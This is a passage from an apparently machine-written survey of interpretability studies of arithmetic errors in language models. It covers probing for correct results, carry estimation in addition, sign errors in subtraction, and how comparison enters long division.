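| Wrong answers where some layer's probe found the right result | no errors | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Right answers where no layer's probe found the result | 1.4% | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

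The division figures suggest that the model usually computed the right quotient but failed to write it. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the probe gets another chance at each layer and small quotients are common enough to guess. In multiplication, the model may often have failed to compute the product. But the probe also missed the product in 26% of correct answers, so missing it doesn't show that the product was absent.

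Removing layers gives better evidence than steering because it doesn't supply the answer. Some layers seemed to corrupt a correct result from the previous layer, so the team removed three such layers for each operation, one at a time. All three removals reduced division errors, by 27 to 64%, while only one reduced multiplication errors, by 26%. In the division cases, the model may have had the quotient but been about to write something else, such as a decimal. Checking the wrong answers would show whether this happened.

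*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar fault in a counting task, where one MLP replaced a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong one. The detailed analysis used a single prompt per condition.

Other models encode the operands well but have no readable result. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic at the position where it answers. The last digit of each operand was readable there, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Extra training made the sum's last digit readable too, but the model still didn't add reliably beyond the range of its training data.

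### When the right answer is readable beside the wrong one

If a model encodes 325 as 375 in "325 + 471 =", its later layers should contain 846, and a probe should be unable to recover the true sum, 796. If a probe does recover 796, it must be using accurate information about both operands. The error then probably occurs after the model encodes the operands, when it combines them or writes the result.

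The addition experiments by Sun and colleagues fit this description. Their probes could read both the first digit of the correct sum and the digit that Gemma 2 2B was about to write, the latter with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. The team compared the two readings to predict mistakes, since the model is probably wrong when they differ. They also trained some detectors directly on whether the answer was correct. Most were over 90% accurate and some came close to 95%, on a sample where guessing would get 50%. The model normally gets only about 1% of such sums wrong, so a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag about five correct answers for every real error.

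The results were similar when the team mixed 800 subtractions with 800 additions and when they repeated the addition experiments on Phi-3. But the probes could return only a digit from 0 to 9, and the paper doesn't mention negative answers, so the subtraction test probably didn't cover missing minus signs.

The probe results call for caution because the probes had to find only the first digit, and a rough value is often enough to determine it. A model may also hold several copies of an operand, so a probe could read an accurate copy while the model calculates with an inaccurate one.

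Language models sometimes solve a word problem but fail the same calculation in symbolic form. Both versions contain the same numbers, so poor input embeddings can't explain why only one failed. When Naganna and colleagues copied neuron activity from the solved word problem into the failed symbolic version, they corrected about 90% of division failures and 80 to 85% of multiplication failures.

### Accurate columns and uncertain carries

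Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, traced errors to a step between the operands and the answer. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and probed its final layer as the model wrote one of the answer's middle digits. The probes recovered the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6% accuracy, the carry into the column with 96.8% and the correct digit of the answer with 94.9%. Most of the model's errors were off by one, as if it had added the column correctly but used the wrong carry.

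The team explains this with a quantity they call the carry potential. For the hundreds column in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so

carry potential = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is the whole-number part of the potential, 1. If the model has only a noisy estimate of the potential, it should make most of its mistakes when the true potential is close to a whole number. The error rates followed this pattern, and the best fit gave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential of 1.01 would give the wrong carry about 42% of the time, and a potential of 1.10 only about 2% of the time.

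Wen and colleagues also rebuilt the answers from the probes' readings, which gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. This suggests that the carry is the main source of error, though part of the difference comes from their choice of probe, since the carry probe they used was 92% accurate and their other one reached 97%.

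Neither explanation fully accounts for these errors, because the model reads the operands' digits accurately but then computes a noisy value from them and has to compare that value with a threshold. Borrowing in a − b also requires a comparison, since it depends on whether a's lower digits form a smaller number than b's. The study covered only addition, but if its finding extends to subtraction, models should misjudge the borrow from the hundreds more often in 523 − 124, where 23 is just below 24, than in 523 − 189.

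### What happens when a and b change places

Swapping the operands of a subtraction changes their order but not their values. A model that encodes 329 as 339 should therefore write 14 for 329 − 325 and −14 for 325 − 329, with the same error in magnitude. If it encodes 329 as 319, it should write −6 and 6, with the wrong sign both times. Encoding errors should therefore add unwanted minus signs about as often as they remove necessary ones. A model that always treats the first operand as larger should get 329 − 325 right and 325 − 329 wrong.

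A model that can't encode or write negative results would fail in the same one-sided way as a model that doesn't encode which number is larger. The last column of the table distinguishes these two faults, because there the model only has to repeat a negative number, which requires no comparison.

| Fault | 329 − 325 | 325 − 329 | 325 + 329 and 329 + 325 | −4 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads 329 | wrong | wrong | both wrong | right |
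| The model always treats the first operand as larger | right | wrong | both right | right |
| The model can't encode or write negative results | right | wrong | both right | wrong |

Part of Jobanputra and colleagues' data works as a swap test, though they did not present it as one, because the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models answered every pair of different digits in both orders. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect when the larger digit came first and nearly always wrong when it came second, so it must have solved almost every pair in one order and failed it in the other. Misread operands can't explain failures that occur almost entirely in one order. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 problems were random samples, so they allow only a comparison of averages.

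Order can matter even when the answer doesn't depend on it. Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested Gemma-2-2B on additions with operands of one to eight digits. Accuracy was generally higher when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. The two orders used separately sampled problems rather than the same pairs reversed, but the result shows why a swap test needs addition as a control:

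order effect = (accuracy on a − b minus accuracy on b − a) − (accuracy on a + b minus accuracy on b + a), with a larger than b

Qwen3-8B got almost every addition right, so the second bracket is close to zero and the model's subtraction failures are not a general effect of the order of the two numbers.

The position of the larger number can't explain the errors either, because the models failed on −7 + 3 as well as on 3 − 7. The errors depend on the sign of the answer, which is consistent with the last two faults in the table. The sinusoidal probes can't distinguish between those two faults because they cover only numbers from 0 to 999, so they don't measure how well a model encodes −4.

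A model can also have more than one of these faults. Llama 3 1B would be a good model for measuring them together, since the numbers its probe misreads are known. Errors from misreading should occur mostly in pairs that contain those numbers, whichever number comes first. Comparison errors should occur in all kinds of pairs, mainly when the smaller number comes first.

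## Where comparison enters division, and what has been tested

Swapping the operands of a subtraction changes only the sign of the result, but swapping the operands of a division changes its size. For example, 325 ÷ 329 is about 0.988, and 329 ÷ 325 is about 1.012. When the dividend (the first operand) is smaller than the divisor (the second), a model that answers directly in decimal form must begin with a 0, just as it must begin with a minus sign for 325 − 329.

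Long division requires more comparisons, because each digit of the quotient depends on one. There is much less evidence about how models handle these comparisons than about subtraction. Most of it comes from models that write out their steps. Studies of models that answer directly have mostly left out problems in which the dividend is smaller than the divisor.

### Comparisons in long division

Long division works from left to right. At each step, the remainder so far and the next digit of the dividend form a partial dividend T. The next digit of the quotient is the largest q for which q times the divisor does not exceed T:

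q × divisor ≤ T < (q + 1) × divisor

For 7,938 ÷ 27 = 294, the steps are:

| Partial dividend T | Largest multiple of 27 that fits | Next multiple, too large | Quotient digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 × 27 = 0 | 1 × 27 = 27 | 0 (not written) | 7 |
| 79 | 2 × 27 = 54 | 3 × 27 = 81 | 2 | 25 |
| 253 | 9 × 27 = 243 | 10 × 27 = 270 | 9 | 10 |
| 108 | 4 × 27 = 108 | 5 × 27 = 135 | 4 | 0 |

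A wrong quotient digit shows up in the remainder. Writing 3 instead of 2 for the first digit leaves 79 − 81 = −2. Writing 8 instead of 9 for the second leaves 253 − 216 = 37, which is larger than the divisor, 27. The next partial dividend is then 378, which is 14 × 27, so no single digit can be correct in the next place.

At the last step, 4 × 27 equals T exactly, as happens at the end of every division without a remainder. A model that accepted only multiples smaller than T would write 3 and leave a remainder of 27. Equality is also the worst case for a model that estimates T ÷ 27 from noisy values, as Qwen3-4B seems to estimate carries in addition. The ratios in the last three rows are about 2.93, about 9.37 and exactly 4. An estimate of 9.37 can be 3% too high or too low without changing the digit, but even a slight underestimate of 4 changes the digit to 3. If the noise is symmetric,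 such a model should get this digit wrong about half the time.

### Which step fails when models write out a division

When a model writes out every step, researchers can see where a solution first goes wrong. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model on 200 worked long divisions to find remainders for numbers of up to eight digits. The model worked on a grid and found each quotient digit by adding the divisor repeatedly until the total exceeded T. After each addition, it compared the total with T and wrote down which was larger.

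The model solved 81.8% of 500 test problems. Recchia sorted the 91 wrong solutions by their first error:

| First error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Copying the final answer | 44 |
| Copying a number from one part of the grid to another | 13 |
| Copying the problem at the start | 12 |
| Comparing two numbers | 12 |
| Subtracting | 6 |
| Other, mostly skipped steps | 4 |

About three quarters of these were copying errors. Comparison errors make up 12 of the other 22, but comparison was not necessarily the hardest operation. For 7,938 ÷ 27, the procedure takes at least 18 comparisons and only three subtractions. If that is typical, a single comparison was less likely to fail than a single subtraction.

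A separate program corrected the model whenever it misread a digit on the grid, so misread digits can't explain the comparison errors. With an earlier version of the worked examples, the model often failed to identify the larger of two multi-digit numbers. Recchia then revised the examples to spell out which digits to compare, and accuracy improved, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Several of the remaining comparison errors involved six- or seven-digit numbers.

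The worked examples also contained short notes, such as "larger" after a comparison. Without any notes, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 60.2%. The notes also included sums and digit counts, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing comparisons. Once "larger" is in the text, the model can use it in later steps without having to keep a relational encoding in its hidden states.

Shen, Shen and Zhu (2024), in *RevOrder*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to write sums, differences and products with the last digit first, so that it knows each carry or borrow by the time it needs it. This doesn't help with choosing a quotient digit, which the model still has to estimate in one go. It then multiplies and subtracts to check the estimate. For 948 ÷ 12, an estimate of 8 tens gives

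948 − 12 × 80 = −12

The negative result shows that 8 is too large, so the model writes a marker and tries 7. The sign of the subtraction serves as the comparison. A model with the missing-minus error would get 12 instead of −12, continue with 12 ÷ 12 = 1, and answer 81 instead of 79.

The trained model solved 99.4% of 1,000 division problems with a 12-digit dividend and a 6-digit divisor. Without examples of retries in its training data, it solved about 84%. These quotients have six or seven digits, so 84% corresponds to about 97% accuracy per digit if errors are independent.

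Shen and colleagues traced all the division errors to wrong quotient estimates, but the model made only six errors on this task, with 99.4% accuracy. In the one error they print, the model wrote 8 instead of 9 and did not retry. An estimate that is too low leaves a positive remainder, so the model has to detect the mistake by recognizing that the remainder is too large, without a minus sign to reveal it. The training data included both estimates that were too low and estimates that were too high, but one example can't show which kind the model missed more often.

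A wrong quotient digit can come from an error in multiplication rather than in comparison. To choose 9 for the second digit of 7,938 ÷ 27, a model has to work out 9 × 27 and compare the product with 253, so an error in either step could give the same wrong digit.

The division procedure in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) separates these operations. It divides the leading part of T by the divisor's first digit, caps the result at 9, and lowers it by 1 while its product with the divisor exceeds T. For T = 108 and a divisor of 27, the leading part is 10 and the first estimate is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Since 5 × 27 = 135 is larger than 108, the estimate drops to 4. The procedure stops there because 4 × 27 = 108. Replacing 27 with 20 can only make the estimate too high, so the procedure doesn't need to check for one that is too low. Solutions from a model trained on this procedure would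 show whether it failed at the multiplication or at the comparison.

This procedure requires the whole dividend to be at least as large as the divisor. *Recursion of Thought* (2023), an earlier method for breaking problems into smaller ones, also handles smaller dividends, because it always starts a division by comparing the two operands. If the dividend is smaller, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is the dividend. If the two are equal, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 0.

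### How small transformers divide without written steps

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on multiplication, addition and division. For division by a single digit, a one-layer model solved 31.7% of problems with one attention head, 86.2% with two and 99.8% with three. The attention patterns suggest that the three heads attend to different pairs of digits, which the MLP then combines.

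Their account of the method contains a comparison that they don't mention. To continue a division, the model needs the remainder from the previous step. Qiu and colleagues calculate it from the last digits alone:

remainder = previous digit of the dividend − last digit of (previous quotient digit × divisor)

In 138 ÷ 6, the first quotient digit is 2 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the formula gives the correct remainder, 3 − 2 = 1. In 208 ÷ 8, the first quotient digit is also 2 and 2 × 8 = 16. The formula gives 0 − 6 = −6, but the correct remainder is 4. The model has to add 10 whenever the first digit in the formula is smaller than the second, which is also when subtraction requires a borrow.

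With random digits, this happens in roughly one step in six, so a model that solves 99.8% of the problems must handle it somehow. It could compare the two digits or have memorised the remainder for each combination. The team measured attention and learning speed but did not look for either mechanism.

With three-digit divisors, the one-layer model solved only 1.2% of problems. Its accuracy on each digit of the quotient, for eight-digit dividends, was:

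| Position in the quotient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 98.7% |
| Second | 89.1% |
| Third | 45.8% |
| Fourth | 12.7% |
| Fifth | 10.5% |
| Last | 90.5% |

Accuracy falls to the level of guessing as errors in the remainders build up, then recovers at the last digit. Qiu and colleagues explain that a model can often guess the last digit of the quotient from the last digits of the operands. In 7,938 ÷ 27, the quotient must end in 4, because 4 is the only digit whose product with 7 ends in 8. This works only when the division is exact, as it is in the paper's examples.

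A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to compare 4 × 27 with 108. That final equality should be the hardest comparison for a model with noisy values, but it is also the only one the model may be able to skip. Accuracy on the last digit of exact divisions is therefore a poor test of comparison. Problems with a remainder would be better, because the last digits alone don't determine their answer.

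The team also trained models to write intermediate steps, such as "167 ÷ 256 = 0, 167", where 0 is the quotient and 167 is the remainder. Written steps raised accuracy from 1.2% to 83.9%, and adding layers as well raised it to 100%. The first step divides the first three digits of the dividend by the divisor, and with random digits the divisor is larger about half the time. The deeper model's perfect accuracy is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn when to write 0, but the team did not examine how it does so.

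### Dividing by 3 in different bases

Comparison matters less when the divisor never changes. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to divide whole numbers up to 200,000 by 3 and write the whole-number quotient. The numbers were in base 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 or 20. The paper reports how many different training numbers a model needed in each base to get 90% of unseen numbers right.

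Suppose that the previous step leaves a remainder r and the next digit is d. In base B, the partial dividend is

T = B × r + d

If B is a multiple of 3, so is B × r, and the new remainder depends only on the digit d. In base 6, for example, the digit 4 always leaves a remainder of 1. In base 10, it leaves 1, 2 or 0, depending on whether r is 0, 1 or 2, so each remainder depends on all the digits before it.

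Models needed 425 to 534 training numbers in bases 6 and 12, and 2,408 to 3,711 in the other four bases. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had expected little difference between the bases because the remainder passes from left to right, the direction in which the model writes its answer. The result suggests that division is harder to learn when each remainder depends on earlier digits.

The experiments don't test comparison, because a model can divide by 3 without it. In base 10, T can only be a whole number from 0 to 29, so the model could memorise the quotient digit and remainder for each of the 30 values. There would be 270 cases for a divisor of 27 and 49,050 for all two-digit divisors together. Memorising becomes less plausible as the number of divisors grows, so a study of comparison in division would need many divisors.

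### Layers that all four operations share

Larger pretrained models seem to use some of the same layers for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) replaced the output of one GPT-J component at a time with its output on a different arithmetic question, and measured how much this raised the probability of the different question's answer. At the last token, the effect of the MLPs peaked around layers 19 and 20 for all four operations.

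To find out what these layers contribute, the team repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that had different operands but the same answer. MLPs in the second half of the network, at the last token, then accounted for 4.4% of the total MLP effect, down from 40.2%. The late MLPs therefore seem to provide information about the answer, while attention carries the operands to them.

Division and subtraction could use the same comparison in these layers if both depend on comparing the operands, but a shared layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Layer 19 also had the largest effect among the late MLPs when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt. Of the 400 most influential dimensions of its output, only 22 to 23% were the same for retrieval and arithmetic, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The team did not report the same overlap for subtraction and division.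 Individual neurons in other models favour particular division results, which is also compatible with separate mechanisms inside one layer.

In any case, the questions could not show whether the model compares the operands. For GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues kept only questions whose operands and answer were whole numbers from 1 to 300, which excludes every subtraction with a zero or negative answer and every division with a dividend smaller than the divisor. A model that always assumed the first operand was larger would be no less accurate on these questions.

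Division was nevertheless the least accurate operation in every model the team tested on two-operand questions. GPT-J got 40.8% of divisions and 78.0% of subtractions right. The original LLaMA 7B got 88.7% and 99.8% right, although its answers had to be single digits. The first operand was never smaller than the second, so these errors can't come from dividing a smaller number by a larger one.

### Dividing a smaller number by a larger one

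A brief search turned up no study that probes language models for which operand is larger in division prompts, and none that reports accuracy separately for dividends smaller and larger than the divisor. Some published tests include both cases but combine the results.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks. In the division task, models had to give a decimal answer for operands between −1,000 and 1,000, so the dividend had the smaller magnitude in about half the problems. The published scores average over many tasks. GPT-5 scored 97% overall, so if all 14 tasks counted equally, its accuracy on division could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

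Ni describes division as the hardest of the four operations but gives no separate division score for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3. Across all the number tasks in one benchmark, Gemini 3's accuracy on inputs longer than the standard range rose from 63.4% with minimal reasoning to 85.0% with extended reasoning. Current models may therefore divide much better when they can write out the steps, but these scores don't measure division separately at either reasoning level.

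Even a separate division score can be hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4, a much older model, got 94% of divisions right with one-digit operands, 29% with three-digit operands and 0% with five-digit operands. The test probably required decimal answers. If whole-number quotients had been enough, always answering 0 would have scored about 50% on the five-digit problems, because the dividend is smaller than the divisor in about half of them. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of calculating many decimal places.

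Tests of whole-number division also need a control for models that write 0 as a fallback answer, as Pythia-6.9B may have done in the study of pattern-matching neurons. One control is to count how often the model writes 0 when the dividend is slightly larger than the divisor. Decimal division gives more information, because the answers to 325 ÷ 329 and 200 ÷ 329 both begin with 0 but have different decimals.

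Division could also help explain why base models leave out the minus sign. They may have a strong bias toward starting an answer with a digit, which would not cause an error on 3 ÷ 7 because the correct answer starts with a digit. If they instead put the larger operand first, they should answer 2, the whole-number quotient of 7 ÷ 3. A model that writes 4 for 3 − 7 but 0.43 for 3 ÷ 7 would therefore probably have the order of the operands available and fail only to write the sign.

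A probe would be harder to interpret in division than in subtraction. As the first section showed, a linear probe can find the larger operand by subtracting one stored logarithm from the other. In division, that difference also determines the quotient, so the probe could be detecting the model's estimate of the answer. An intervention would have the same problem, because moving the hidden state from "a is smaller" to "a is larger" along the probe's direction would also change the quotient. To find a separate comparison, researchers would have to hold the estimated quotient fixed, which is difficult because the quotient determines which operand is larger.

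Any such probe would also need an untrained network as a control. On a different arithmetic task in base 8, Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by 16 with perfect accuracy from a network with random weights. The leading digit of the result was a better test of learning, with probe accuracy of 85.2% on the untrained network and 99.5% on the trained one. Which operand is larger also depends mostly on leading digits, so a probe for operand order could score well even on an untrained network.
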